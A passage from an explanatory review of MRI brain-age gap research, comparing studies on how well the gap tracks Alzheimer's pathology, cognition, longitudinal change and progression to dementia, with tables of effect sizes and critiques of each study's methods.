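They used the volumes of 145 brain regions to compute two scores. SPARE-BA is a brain age from a linear model, and SPARE-AD measures how closely a scan resembles those of Alzheimer's patients. They trained SPARE-BA three times, first on 718 cognitively normal people chosen by diagnosis, as usual, and then on 718 cognitively normal people with clearly negative amyloid tests. The third time, they added 718 people with Alzheimer's pathology to the amyloid-negative group, most of whom had dementia or MCI.

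The correlation between the gap and SPARE-AD is based on data from 4,054 people. The last three columns of the table cover people with MCI or dementia and use predicted age instead of the gap, so the bottom row gives the figures for true age as a comparison. The MMSE (Mini-Mental State Examination) is a 30-point test of general cognition.

| Training group | Gap and SPARE-AD | d, Alzheimer's dementia against healthy | Predicted age and amyloid PET | Predicted age and tau PET (entorhinal cortex) | Predicted age and MMSE |
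|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 0.51 | 1.33 | 0.26 | 0.23 | −0.50 |
| Amyloid-negative only | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.49 |
| Amyloid-negative plus Alzheimer's pathology | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| None (true age) | | | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.18 |

The design partly explains the fall in d from 1.33 to 0.43. The people with Alzheimer's pathology and the healthy people had the same average age, so any difference between the groups' average predicted ages counted as error, and training reduced it. The model learned to give less weight to regions that the disease affects, such as the lower part of the lateral ventricles, and more to regions such as the cerebellum.

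Training with patients did not reduce accuracy. In cognitively normal people from a common test set, the MAE was 5.80 years for the model trained with patients and 6.03 for the ordinary model, although the first model's training group was also twice as large. A model can evidently predict age without relying on the regions that Alzheimer's disease affects most. An ordinary model uses those regions because nothing in its training discourages it, and most of its sensitivity to Alzheimer's disease comes from them.

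The separated brain age was no more closely related to amyloid than true age was, but it was more closely related to the MMSE score. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that brain ageing contributes to patients' symptoms in its own right. Vascular disease or other pathology that the amyloid and tau tests do not detect could produce the same result.

The amyloid-negative version also bears on the argument about hidden illness in training groups. Snel and Schulz raised d by removing people they thought had early or undiagnosed disease, but d fell when Hwang and colleagues removed amyloid-positive people from their training group. However, only 47 of the 718 people in Hwang's original group were known to be clearly amyloid-positive, and most had no amyloid test, so the two training groups may have differed in other ways.

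### Autopsy findings

Amyloid and tau tests miss several other proteins that damage the ageing brain, some of which are visible only under a microscope. Reynolds and colleagues derived three partly different gaps from the same scans and compared all three with autopsy findings. They used each person's last MRI before death and examined four kinds of pathology.

| Pathology | FreeSurfer gap | SimCLR gap | R-NCE gap |
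|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's changes (plaques and tangles) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lewy bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amyloid in blood-vessel walls | No | Yes | Yes |
| TDP-43 | No | No | No |

"Yes" means a significant association after correction for multiple tests. The team reports p-values for these associations, but p-values depend on the number of brains as well as the strength of the association, so they do not measure how large the effects are.

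The result for Alzheimer's changes is valuable because autopsy is the most reliable way to identify which disease a person had. The Lewy body result is harder to interpret because Lewy bodies often occur alongside plaques and tangles, which could explain the larger gap.

TDP-43 is a protein that forms clumps in many people over 80 and often shrinks the hippocampus. If the gap detected all atrophy equally well, it should be larger in these people. The link may have gone undetected because local damage to a small structure has little effect on a model that draws on the whole brain, or because there were too few autopsies. Either way, a normal gap would be poor evidence that a person is free of TDP-43 disease, which can cause memory loss very similar to that of Alzheimer's disease.

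### Thinking ability, and an argument between reviewers

Fluid cognition covers the abilities that decline most with age, such as memory, attention and processing speed. Tetereva and Pat asked how much the brain-age gap adds to age itself in explaining differences in these abilities. They studied 504 largely healthy people aged 36 to 100. Age alone accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in fluid cognition. They then added brain age to the regression and measured the improvement:

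unique contribution of brain age = R² (age and brain age) − R² (age alone)

Across the 26 models that Tetereva and Pat tested, adding brain age to chronological age explained at most 1.6 percentage points more of the variation in fluid cognition, and the increase was significant in only 10 models. Among people of the same age, an increase of 1.6 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between brain age and fluid cognition. Using the gap instead of brain age made little difference, because a regression that includes age can recover one from the other. An earlier analysis of more than 17,000 people in UK Biobank, which Tetereva and Pat cite, found that the corrected gap accounted for at most 0.6 per cent of the variation in any of six cognitive measures.

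The scans contained much more information about cognition than brain age captured. Tetereva and Pat trained models on the same brain measurements to predict fluid cognition directly, and tested them on people not used in training. These predictions, which they call "brain cognition", explained up to about 11 percentage points of the variation in fluid cognition beyond what age and brain age together explained.

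A reviewer at eLife objected that a model trained to predict cognition will by construction explain more of the variation in cognition than a model trained to predict age, so its advantage does not prove that it is a better biomarker. The reviewer suggested that the advantage would disappear if the team checked the predictions against a separate measure of cognition and removed the original score from them, as researchers remove age from brain age. Tetereva and Pat agreed that brain cognition was not meant as an alternative and presented it as an upper limit that shows how much information about cognition the gap misses. The editors rated the evidence in the April 2024 version inadequate, but the final version is rated "solid".

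The objection weakens the 11-point figure but not the 1.6-point figure. "Upper limit" is also too strong, since a better model or better scans might extract more.

Tetereva and Pat also accept that their result may not apply to comparisons between patients and healthy people, and the other evidence supports this caution. In people with MCI or dementia, Hwang's ordinary brain age correlated at −0.50 with the MMSE, compared with −0.18 for true age. In the inherited disease, the correlation between the gap and cognition was −0.21 in non-carriers and −0.61 in symptomatic carriers. The gap seems to track cognition closely once disease has caused substantial damage, but only loosely in healthy people.

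### Gaps from PET and functional MRI

There is little evidence so far that models trained on PET scans detect disease earlier than those trained on structural scans, even though proteins and metabolism often change before the brain shrinks. *When Age Is More Than a Number*, a 2025 review by Doering, Hoenig and colleagues, describes gaps from FDG-PET, which shows how much glucose each part of the brain uses. These gaps correlated with structural gaps, but they had only weak links to markers of Alzheimer's pathology and were not significantly raised in people whose MCI later became Alzheimer's dementia.

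A plausible reason, according to the review, is that ordinary ageing lowers glucose use mainly in the frontal lobes, which Alzheimer's disease reaches late. A model that estimates age from the frontal lobes will therefore miss the early stages of the disease. Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal lobes early, and Lee and colleagues found that the FDG gap, but not the structural gap, was raised in people with MCI who later developed it.

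One group trained a model on tau PET scans, and its brain-age estimates were close to true age in healthy people and increased with the severity of Alzheimer's disease. This is encouraging, but a link between the model's gap and Alzheimer's disease is unsurprising because the scans measure tau directly. Doering and colleagues knew of no brain-age model that used amyloid PET.

Functional MRI gives less consistent results. The review reports larger gaps in Alzheimer's dementia, but no link between the gap and amyloid or tau levels in cognitively impaired people with abnormal amyloid. It describes preclinical inherited disease as another negative case, but the paper it cites, by Gonneaud and colleagues, is titled *Accelerated functional brain aging in pre-clinical familial Alzheimer's disease*. Millar and colleagues describe research of this kind as finding a larger gap in mutation carriers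 and an association with amyloid PET.

Early disease might even lower the functional gap. *Brain Age as a Biomarker in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) discusses the idea that the brain compensates for early amyloid damage by strengthening some connections, which could make its activity look younger for a time. If so, a low functional gap could mean either a healthy brain or the first stage of the disease.

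Doering and colleagues are more optimistic about the structural gap, and suggest testing it alongside amyloid PET to select people for clinical trials. One of them, James Cole, advises and holds shares in the companies BrainKey and Claritas HealthTech. Their review nevertheless describes the structural gap only as a marker of visible changes that does not directly reflect the underlying processes.

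### Is the gap a measure of atrophy?

Much of this evidence fits the explanation that the structural gap measures tissue loss and is linked to amyloid and tau only because they eventually cause that loss. Amyloid can build up for many years with little effect on brain shape, which would explain why the differences are small in cognitively normal people and larger in MCI.

Millar and colleagues compared how early the brain-age gap and three ordinary measurements from the same scans separated carriers of inherited Alzheimer's disease from non-carriers. The gap separated them 6.9 years before expected onset, cortical thickness in regions typical of Alzheimer's disease 6.8 years before, thickness of the precuneus (a region on the inner side of the parietal lobe) 6.7 years before, and hippocampal volume 5.0 years before. When the team repeated the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the data,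 the gap's timing did not differ significantly from that of any of the other measurements.

Phosphorylated tau fits less well. Millar and colleagues measured pTau-181, which seems to respond mainly to early amyloid build-up, yet it correlated with the gap about as strongly as NfL did and more strongly than amyloid PET. They found this surprising and concluded that the relationships may be more complex than expected. The markers' shared timing in mutation carriers may explain part of the result.

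Cumplido-Mayoral and colleagues point out that the cortex thins with age not only because nerve cells die, but also because the fine branches and connections between them shrink. This shrinkage could raise the gap without raising NfL.

Unlike a gap from one scan, NfL roughly indicates how fast damage is happening now, because it rises while nerve fibres are being damaged. A person who lost tissue years ago, or always had a thin cortex, could therefore have a large gap and normal NfL. In cognitively normal people, Cumplido-Mayoral and colleagues found no link between the gap and how fast the cortex thinned over the next three years (β = 0.05, 95 per cent interval −0.04 to 0.15). They suggest that three years may have been too short, or that the gap partly reflects differences from early life rather than the current speed of ageing.

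## Following the same people over years

Several different histories can lead to the same brain-age gap. One 70-year-old with a gap of +5 years may have had a brain that looked five years too old throughout adult life. Another may have had a typical brain until 50 and then aged at 1.25 times the normal pace, since 0.25 × 20 = 5. A third may have lost tissue in a head injury at 40 and aged normally before and after it. If pace means years of brain ageing per calendar year, the same sum describes all three:

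gap = lifelong offset + past damage + (pace − 1) × years at that pace

One scan gives only the total gap. A second scan four years later would show the first and third people still at +5 and the second at +6. Only the second person's brain is ageing faster than normal, though many papers call any positive gap "accelerated ageing".

Single scans of many people can give evidence about whether brains age at different paces, because differences in pace add up over time. Gaps would vary more among 80-year-olds than among 50-year-olds if brains aged at different paces, but equally at both ages if all gaps were lifelong offsets. Smith, Miller and Nichols (2025), in *Characterising ongoing brain aging and baseline effects from cross-sectional data*, present a method for separating lifelong offsets from differences in pace in a large sample. They conclude that lifelong offsets probably account for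 most of the variation in the single gap usually calculated for each person. When they estimated several distinct patterns of brain ageing for each person, however, the pace of some patterns varied strongly between people.

### Do people with larger gaps change faster?

The direct test is to scan the same people again. Vidal-Pineiro, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Individual variations in ‘brain age’ relate to early-life factors*, trained a model on 38,682 UK Biobank participants who had one scan each. The model combined many small decision trees and used 365 measurements from the structural scan. They then calculated gaps, corrected for age bias, for 1,372 other participants who had two scans about 2.3 years apart. To check the result, they repeated the analysis with LASSO, a linear method that drops unhelpful measurements, and in a sample that combined AIBL with Lifebrain, a collection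 of five European cohorts. This sample had 1,500 people, about 4,200 scans and up to 11 years of follow-up.

The team calculated how much each person's gap changed per year and asked whether it grew faster in people with larger gaps. They used each person's average gap across visits because a chance error that raises the first gap also makes the later change look smaller.

| Sample and method | People | Yearly change in the gap for each year of gap | p |
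|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, decision trees | 1,372 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
| UK Biobank, LASSO | 1,372 | −0.003 | 0.65 |
| Lifebrain, decision trees | 1,500 | −0.007 | 0.53 |

If gaps came from differences in pace, these slopes should be positive. Someone who reached +5 by ageing at 1.25 times the normal pace for 20 years gains another 0.25 years of gap each year, which is 0.05 for each year of gap. When offsets and paces are unrelated, the expected slope is

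slope = share of the variation in gaps that comes from pace / years at that pace

The team's equivalence tests, which measure how large an effect the data can rule out, excluded slopes above 0.010 in all three analyses. If people's paces began to differ 20 years ago, pace can explain at most a fifth (0.010 × 20) of the variation in their gaps. The limit is higher if the differences began earlier.

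Two scans two years apart give a noisy measure of change, and Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how reliable it is. Noise in the yearly change widens the uncertainty around the slope, which the equivalence tests take into account, but does not bias the slope towards zero. The change in the gap also reflected real change in the brain. In all three analyses, it was related to a single score summarising the yearly changes in the brain measurements themselves. The average gap was not related to this score in any of the analyses, though it was associated with faster change in a few single features, mainly growth of the lateral ventricles.

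The spread of the gaps supports the same conclusion. In both collections, it was about 0.4 years wider among the oldest participants than among the youngest. In UK Biobank, a typical gap rose from roughly 2.7 to 3.1 years across almost four decades of age. If people's brains had aged at different paces since age 45, that increase would imply a standard deviation in pace of only about 0.04, and a pace of 1.25 would be very rare among volunteers like these.

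The team then looked for early-life influences on the gap. Among 770 people with normal birth weights, each extra kilogram at birth was associated with a gap 0.70 years smaller, but birth weight was unrelated to the change in the gap. A genetic score for high brain age, built from the DNA and gaps of the training group, predicted gaps in the test group but not how fast those gaps grew.

These links are weak evidence that the gap mostly dates from early life. Birth weight explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the gap and the genetic score about 2 per cent. The genetic result is also partly circular, because the team designed the score to predict the gap. Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues point out that damage that occurred in middle age and then stopped would fit the null result just as well. They also cite the Dunedin Study, in which people with older-looking brains at 45 already had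 poorer cognitive function and brain health at age three.

Later studies also found that a single gap predicts little about future change. Korbmacher, Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Cross‐Sectional Brain Age Assessments Are Limited in Predicting Future Brain Change*, using scans of 39,325 people in UK Biobank, with 2,520 follow-ups one to seven years later. Dörfel and colleagues found only small associations between the gaps from six public packages and grey matter loss.

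### What training on age leaves out

The 2026 preprint *Reconsidering Brain Age* argues that this weakness comes from the training. A model trained to predict age gives more weight to features that change similarly in everyone than to features that change at different rates in different people, and this weighting can also hide a disease.

Suppose one brain measure has a lifelong offset that varies between people with a standard deviation of 3 years, and it changes at the same pace in everyone. A second measure is the same in everyone at 50, but then changes at a pace that varies with a standard deviation of 0.25 years per year. By 70, the second measure has a standard deviation of 0.25 × 20 = 5 years, so it predicts age less accurately than the first. The most accurate combination of the two gives it a weight of only 0.26. About three-quarters of the variance in the resulting brain-age gap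 then comes from lifelong offsets, whereas a gap based on the second measure alone would reflect only differences in pace.

After simulations supported the argument, the team tested it on real scans with a linear model and a tree-based model, both trained on UK Biobank data. The first test used birth weight, which is fixed and so cannot be a sign of ageing. People with lower birth weights had larger gaps, which would usually be interpreted as accelerated ageing, but their repeated scans showed no faster change. The regression did not adjust for adult head size, even though it is related to birth weight. Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues adjusted for head size and still found the link.

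For the second test, the team used tau PET scans from four studies of older adults, including ADNI, to classify each person as tau-positive or tau-negative. They then compared how strongly the brain-age gap and simple volume measurements were related to tau status. A single measurement of hippocampal volume was more sensitive than the gap. The comparison somewhat favours the hippocampus, because the team chose it knowing that Alzheimer's disease damages it. But hippocampal volume was also an input to the brain-age models, so the information was available, and training the models to predict age diluted it.

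*Reconsidering Brain Age* describes these tests as a proof of concept, yet concludes that nobody should interpret the gap as a marker of brain ageing or brain health. That conclusion is stronger than the tests support. They show that a gap can reflect a stable difference and can miss some disease, but they do not show how much of a particular patient's gap is stable.

### When the gap itself changes

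The change between two brain-age gaps might be a better guide to the pace of ageing than the size of one gap. Interpreting that change requires a comparison group, because even a healthy person's brain age may not advance by exactly one year per year. Most brain-age models are trained to recognise the effects of ageing by comparing people of different ages. *Mapping human brain charts cross-sectionally and longitudinally* shows that such comparisons underestimate the change in standard MRI measures that researchers find when they follow the same people. A slowly widening gap could therefore be normal.

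Cheng, Yue and colleagues, in *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function*, applied the brain-age model pyment to 81 healthy older people in Singapore. They calculated each person's yearly change in the gap over the first three visits, which spanned 3.6 years on average, and followed their test scores for almost eight years. People whose gaps grew faster declined faster in executive function, the ability to plan and to switch between tasks (standardised slope −0.38, p = 0.0017). The link remained when the team counted only the decline after the last of those scans, so the change in the gap predicted later decline. They found no such link for memory, attention or processing speed.

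The gap at the first visit was also associated with faster decline, but that slope of −0.25 was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems that only change in the gap matters. With 81 people, the 95 per cent interval around the estimate of −0.38 for change runs from about −0.6 to −0.15, which includes −0.25. In a separate group of Singaporean children, a faster-growing gap was associated with better later performance, because an older-looking brain is a sign of maturity at that age.

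*Brain Age Gap Progression in Individuals at Risk for Neurodegeneration* (Scheffel and Sihag, 2026) used covariance neural networks to study cognitively healthy people in Montreal's PREVENT-AD study, all of whom had a parent or several siblings with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. In the 103 people with repeated scans, the average gap did not change significantly over time (−0.02 years per year, p = 0.64). But it grew faster in those who began with a higher Alzheimer's Progression Score, which combines several kinds of measurement to estimate how far the disease has advanced before symptoms appear. Each extra point on the score was associated with the gap growing by an additional 0.126 years per year (p = 0.013, 71 people).

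In the same study, people whose progression scores rose faster had brain-age gaps that rose more slowly (correlation −0.43), although the two should rise together if both track the disease. Scheffel and Sihag suggest that the two measures change at different stages. Random error could also contribute, since someone whose first score is too high by chance will seem to progress slowly afterwards. The analysis of paired changes covers 66 people.

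### Models trained on change

As a remedy, the preprint proposes training models on differences in how people change, and two teams have built models that use change in training. Whitman, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *DunedinPACNI estimates the longitudinal Pace of Aging from a single brain image*, used data from the Dunedin Study, which had measured 19 markers of the heart, lungs, kidneys, metabolism, immune system and teeth at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45. Each person's average decline across these markers was their "Pace of Aging". The team trained a regularised linear model to predict that pace from 315 brain measurements taken at 45 in 860 of the participants. Because everyone was the same age, the model could not learn to predict age.

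In people left out of the training, predicted and measured pace of ageing correlated at 0.42, so the prediction accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in measured pace. Predictions from repeat scans of the same person had an ICC of 0.94. In new data, people with a faster predicted pace lost hippocampal volume faster, with standardised slopes of −0.15 among 1,302 people in ADNI and −0.09 among 4,601 in UK Biobank. The statistical evidence for these associations is strong, but they correspond to only about 2 per cent of the variation in shrinkage in ADNI and 1 per cent in UK Biobank.

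In a preregistered analysis, Whitman and colleagues compared DunedinPACNI with the brainageR gap, using the same people and scans. DunedinPACNI's associations with cognition, brain shrinkage, frailty and death were similar to or stronger than the gap's. In UK Biobank, a one-unit increase was associated with a 32 per cent higher risk of death for DunedinPACNI and a 24 per cent higher risk for the gap. The two measures correlated at only 0.17 in ADNI and 0.31 in UK Biobank, and together they usually predicted more than either alone.

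This is a fair comparison of two finished tools, but it does not isolate the effect of training on change rather than age. BrainageR also uses different inputs, a different algorithm and different training data, any of which could explain the difference. A cleaner test would train the same linear model on the same 315 measurements to predict age. DunedinPACNI also still works from one scan. If people whose brains have been smaller since childhood tend to have bodies that age faster, the model will estimate a fast pace of aging from that lifelong difference.

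Brain-PACE avoids that problem by requiring two scans. Maddox, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-PACE*, trained a network on 2,780 pairs of scans from 711 healthy people in ADNI, AIBL and OASIS-3. The same network processes both scans and subtracts one set of features from the other, which removes much of what stayed the same. It then estimates how much time passed between them, up to eight years. Dividing that estimate by the true interval gives the pace:

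pace = predicted interval / true interval

If two scans taken three years apart look four years apart, the pace is 1.33. The team also adjusted the pace for errors that depend on the time between scans. In healthy people left out of the training, the average adjusted pace was 0.98. In 68 people with MCI from ADNI, it was 1.33, and 43 per cent of them exceeded the 95th percentile of the healthy group.

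To test whether the paired design mattered, Maddox and colleagues built an ordinary brain-age model with the same kind of network and the same training objective. They ran it on both scans and calculated pace from the difference between the two predicted ages. The table gives the results in people with MCI.

| | Brain-PACE | Pace from two brain ages |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Above the healthy 95th percentile | 43% | 21% |
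| Correlation with tau, posterior cingulate | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with tau, entorhinal cortex | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with difficulty in daily tasks | 0.35 | 0.25 |

All three correlations for Brain-PACE remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but none of the correlations for the pace calculated from two brain ages did. The gap from a single scan was related to hippocampal volume and clinical severity, but not significantly to tau.

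This comparison is fairer than the one for DunedinPACNI, because the main difference between the models is whether they use one scan or two. But the samples are small. The healthy 95th percentile is based on 81 people, about four of whom lie above it. The difference in correlation is large for the posterior cingulate, a region deep in the back of the brain, but in the entorhinal cortex it could easily be chance with 68 people. In healthy people, Brain-PACE did not estimate intervals significantly better than the ordinary model. Its average error was 0.66 years against 0.81 in the main test group, not a significant difference, and 1.07 against 0.99 in one of the two outside groups.

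Training on time intervals also brings back part of the problem that *Reconsidering Brain Age* describes. When a network is trained to predict the interval in healthy people, any difference in their pace of change counts as an error. Training therefore favors changes that proceed at the same pace in everyone, though lifelong offsets are no longer a problem. Maddox and colleagues also note that their results do not show whether a fast pace predicts later decline.

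### Patients with a diagnosis

The strongest evidence against treating the brain-age gap as a measure of how fast the brain is aging comes from healthy volunteers, whose brains change slowly and at similar rates. Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues excluded people with MCI or Alzheimer's disease from their Lifebrain sample, and they suggest that the gap may reflect current tissue loss more in Alzheimer's patients. Data from families with inherited Alzheimer's disease support this suggestion. Mutation carriers had ordinary gaps until about seven years before their expected onset, so the very large gaps of carriers with symptoms cannot have been present all their lives.

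In *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap*, Scheffel and Sihag (2026) analysed 2,278 scans from 464 people with MCI in ADNI. The brain-age gap grew 0.375 years per year faster in the 253 who were amyloid-positive than in the 211 who were amyloid-negative (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.60). A single pattern of thinning across the whole cortex accounted for 83 per cent of this difference, and no single region contributed more than 8 per cent. Median follow-up was shorter in the amyloid-positive group, at 2.1 years against 3.0. If the people who declined fastest dropped out first, the true difference is larger.

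The amyloid-negative group matters because both groups had MCI and the same model produced their gaps. A lifelong offset cannot make one group's gaps grow faster than the other's. The analysis compared growth between the two groups but did not test whether a larger first gap predicted faster growth, so amyloid-positive people with small first gaps may progress as fast as those with large ones.

Ordinary differences between people remain after a diagnosis. In the ADNI comparison by Sihag and colleagues, the standard deviation of the gap was 2.9 years in healthy people and 4.04 years in people with Alzheimer's dementia. If the disease adds its effect to the usual variation, that variation accounts for about half of the variance in the gap among patients (2.9² / 4.04²). If one patient has a gap of +3 years and another has a gap of +8, the second may have lost more tissue to the disease or may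 have started with an older-looking brain.

Repeated scans could in principle separate these two explanations, but the growth is slow compared with measurement error. At 0.375 years per year, the extra growth in an amyloid-positive patient would take about ten years to exceed a minimal detectable change of 3.7 years.

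## Predicting who will decline, and whether simpler measures do as well

A patient's brain-age gap grows too slowly to track from one visit to the next, but a single measurement could still be useful if it predicted decline. Researchers test this by calculating the gap from one scan, then following people for several years to see who develops MCI or dementia and whose memory gets worse.

The usual analysis is Cox regression, which allows for people who leave the study early. Its main result is a hazard ratio (HR), the factor by which the risk of the outcome changes with each extra year of gap:

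risk at a gap of g years = risk at a gap of 0 × HR^g

With a hazard ratio of 1.04 per year of brain-age gap, someone with a gap of +10 years has 1.48 times the risk (1.04¹⁰) of a similar person with a gap of zero.

A doctor already knows the patient's age and memory scores and can look at the scan, so the gap is worth calculating only if it improves on these. Researchers can test this by including the existing information in the regression and checking whether the hazard ratio for the gap stays above 1. They can also check whether the gap helps to rank patients by risk. The C-index measures how accurate a ranking is, as the share of pairs of patients in which the one who declined first had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing gives a C-index of 0.5, the same as for the AUROC.

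A gap can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose that people who will decline and people who will not differ in their gaps by a d of 0.4, which gives an AUROC of 0.61 for the gap alone. If the gap is independent of the existing tests, the effect sizes combine as

d (combined) = √(d (existing tests)² + d (gap)²)

Adding the brain-age gap raises the AUROC of weak tests from 0.67 to 0.70, but that of good tests only from 0.84 to 0.85. Both improvements would be statistically significant in a large enough study.

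### Six packages against grey matter volume

Dörfel and colleagues followed their study of repeat scans with a test of prognosis, published in January 2026. They registered the analysis plan in advance and ran six public packages on scans from 2,330 ADNI participants, with up to four years of follow-up. For comparison they used a much simpler measure, total grey matter volume divided by the volume inside the skull. The regressions adjusted for age, sex and a measure of image sharpness that reflects head motion.

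The table gives the average gap in healthy people, the size of d for two group comparisons, and the AUROC for predicting which healthy people would develop MCI or dementia within four years.

| Measure | Average gap, healthy (years) | d, Alzheimer's dementia against healthy | d, MCI against healthy | AUROC for conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brainageR | −2.2 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| DeepBrainNet | −4.3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
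| brainage | −11.2 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| ENIGMA | −11.7 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| pyment | −3.4 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| MCCQRNN | −6.9 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Grey matter volume | | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Every brain-age package separated the three diagnostic groups, but none separated dementia from normal cognition better than grey matter volume. Grey matter volume also separated dementia from MCI better, with a d of 0.62 against 0.11 to 0.45 for the packages. Because of dataset shift, the average brain-age gap in healthy people was below zero with every package, and in people with Alzheimer's dementia it was below or close to zero with most packages.

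Only 64 of the roughly 860 healthy people converted within four years. Brain-age gaps from three packages (brainage, ENIGMA and pyment) were significantly associated with conversion, with odds ratios of 1.07 to 1.16 per year of gap. For a woman of average age, the estimated chance of conversion with brainage rose from 7 per cent at one standard deviation below the average gap to 25 per cent at one standard deviation above it. With grey matter volume, the chance rose from 10 per cent for a large volume to 20 per cent for a small one.

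Despite those differences, a model that contained only age, sex and image sharpness had a similar AUROC to models that also contained a gap or grey matter volume. There were so few conversions that the 95 per cent interval for brainage runs from 0.65 to 0.81, so the data cannot rule out a modest gain from the better packages.

The packages also differed on which people had large gaps. After adjustment for diagnosis, correlations between their gaps ranged from 0.37 to 0.69. Even for the most strongly correlated pair, ENIGMA and brainage, Dörfel and colleagues calculate that a healthy person with a gap of +10 years from ENIGMA could have one anywhere from −9 to +8 years from brainage.

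### Memory loss over four years

Dörfel and colleagues also compared the first gap with the change in a composite memory score. In healthy people the strongest correlation was −0.12, for brainageR, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in memory loss. In MCI the correlations ranged from −0.15 to −0.30, and grey matter volume did about as well, at 0.25 (positive because more grey matter is better).

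Alzheimer's dementia was an exception to the general pattern. Correlations between the brain-age gap and memory loss ranged from −0.24 to −0.40, while the correlation for grey matter volume was only 0.06. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for DeepBrainNet and grey matter volume do not overlap, even after allowing for the opposite signs. The paper's summary, that grey matter volume performed comparably across all analyses, leaves out this exception.

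Age may explain some of these results. Dörfel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct the raw gap or the memory score for age. Younger patients tend to have larger gaps, and in Alzheimer's disease they often decline faster, which would produce a correlation even if the gap did not help predict decline once age was known. In healthy people, the omission could hide a real link, because older people have lower raw gaps and lose memory faster. The analysis of conversion adjusted for age, so it does not have this problem.

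At least for pyment, change in the brain-age gap correlated more strongly with memory loss than the baseline gap did, at −0.22 in healthy people, −0.44 in MCI and −0.29 in Alzheimer's dementia. The correlations for grey matter loss were 0.25, 0.29 and 0.36 in the same groups. Both changes took place over the same four years as the memory loss, so these correlations do not show that either one can predict decline.

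### Patients who are already at a memory clinic

Studies in memory clinics have mostly found stronger links. Karim, Aizenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Independent replication of advanced brain age in mild cognitive impairment and dementia*, applied a model trained on mostly White people without significant amyloid to 650 South Korean patients, and followed 366 of the patients for an average of 20 months. The hazard ratio for rapid worsening on a clinical severity scale was 1.94 (95 per cent interval 1.33 to 2.81), after adjustment for factors including age, sex, education, initial severity, the APOE ε4 gene and amyloid status.

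Karim and colleagues' hazard ratio of 1.94 is much larger than 1.04, partly because it is per standard deviation of the gap, not per year. Their published averages and correlations imply a standard deviation of about 4.6 years, so the equivalent hazard ratio per year is 1.94^(1/4.6), or about 1.16, which is still high.

The estimate rests on only 41 people who worsened. Of the 240 patients without dementia at the start, 20 developed it, and the regression had at least ten variables. Hazard ratios from so few events are unstable and tend to be too large. This subgroup's hazard ratio rose from 1.93 to 2.40 as the team added variables.

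Karim and colleagues conclude that the gap outperformed the MMSE and visual ratings of the medial temporal lobes, because only the gap predicted dementia significantly. But the ratings had hazard ratios of 1.57 and 1.69 for the two sides of the brain, with intervals that reach above 2.8, and the gap's interval begins at 1.43, so the ratings could be as good as the gap. Better evidence for the gap is that adding it to a model with amyloid status improved the fit in all three groups the team analysed.

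A newer model gave almost the same hazard ratio, 1.92, according to Yesil (2026) in *Python Deep Learning Framework Predicts Brain Age*, a health-AI company's web post about an article in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. The 954 patients came from the same Korean project, so this is not an independent confirmation, but it shows that the result does not depend on one model. Karim and colleagues found a larger gap in amyloid-positive patients, whereas the newer model's gap had no significant link with amyloid after full adjustment and was associated mainly with white matter damage and a history of stroke. The gap may therefore forecast decline in these patients partly because it reflects vascular disease.

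*Brain-age is associated with progression to dementia in memory clinic patients* (Biondo, Jewell and colleagues, 2022), the largest clinic study, used the health records of 1,140 patients in south London and did not exclude people with other illnesses. It applied brainageR to each patient's scan and excluded anyone diagnosed with dementia within three months of the scan. The hazard ratio for dementia was 1.03 per year of brain-age gap (1.02 to 1.04), after adjustment for age, sex, MMSE score and brain volume as a share of the space inside the skull.

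The gap therefore held some information that brain volume did not, but volume was also a strong predictor. Based on the published figures, a brain volume one standard deviation smaller raised the risk by about 38 per cent, as much as a gap almost 11 years larger.

Half of the London patients who developed dementia were diagnosed within ten months of the scan. Many probably had the disease already, so the gap was partly detecting dementia rather than predicting it. Biondo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with at least three years between scan and diagnosis. The gap was still associated with dementia (hazard ratio 1.06, 1.02 to 1.09), so the link did not depend on the early diagnoses. The MMSE and brain volume were no longer significant, but only 66 people developed dementia in this analysis, and the interval for brain volume was too wide to support a conclusion about it.

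Not every clinic study has found that the gap predicts decline. *Brain age as a biomarker for pathological versus healthy ageing* (Wittens, Denissen and colleagues, 2024) studied patients from eight Belgian memory clinics. Among 323 people with MCI, 102 of whom progressed to Alzheimer's dementia, the gap did not significantly predict who would progress, how soon they would progress, or how fast MMSE scores fell.

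Their model was noisy. It was a linear regression on a short list of brain volumes from commercial software, and its MAE in healthy controls was 8.77 years. In MCI the gaps had a standard deviation of 18 years, and the model predicted an age of 131 for one 80-year-old with dementia. The scans came from three manufacturers' machines at two field strengths. With 102 people who progressed and 221 who did not, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of about 0.33, so it could easily have missed a weaker link.

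### Against visual ratings and amyloid tests

In routine practice, radiologists usually score brain shrinkage by eye on short scales rather than measuring volume, so a more realistic test is whether the gap adds to those scores. *Comparison of Brain Age With Standard MRI Assessment for Dementia Risk Stratification* (De Vries, Farkas and colleagues, *Neurology*, August 2026) tested this in 799 patients at an Amsterdam memory clinic. Of these, 412 had subjective cognitive decline, meaning they reported memory or thinking problems but had normal test results, and 387 had MCI. Over a median follow-up of 3.2 years, 39 people in the first group and 196 in the second developed dementia.

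The visual ratings covered the medial temporal lobes, the parietal lobes, the cortex as a whole and white matter damage. The team added information to the model step by step and measured what the brainageR gap contributed at each step.

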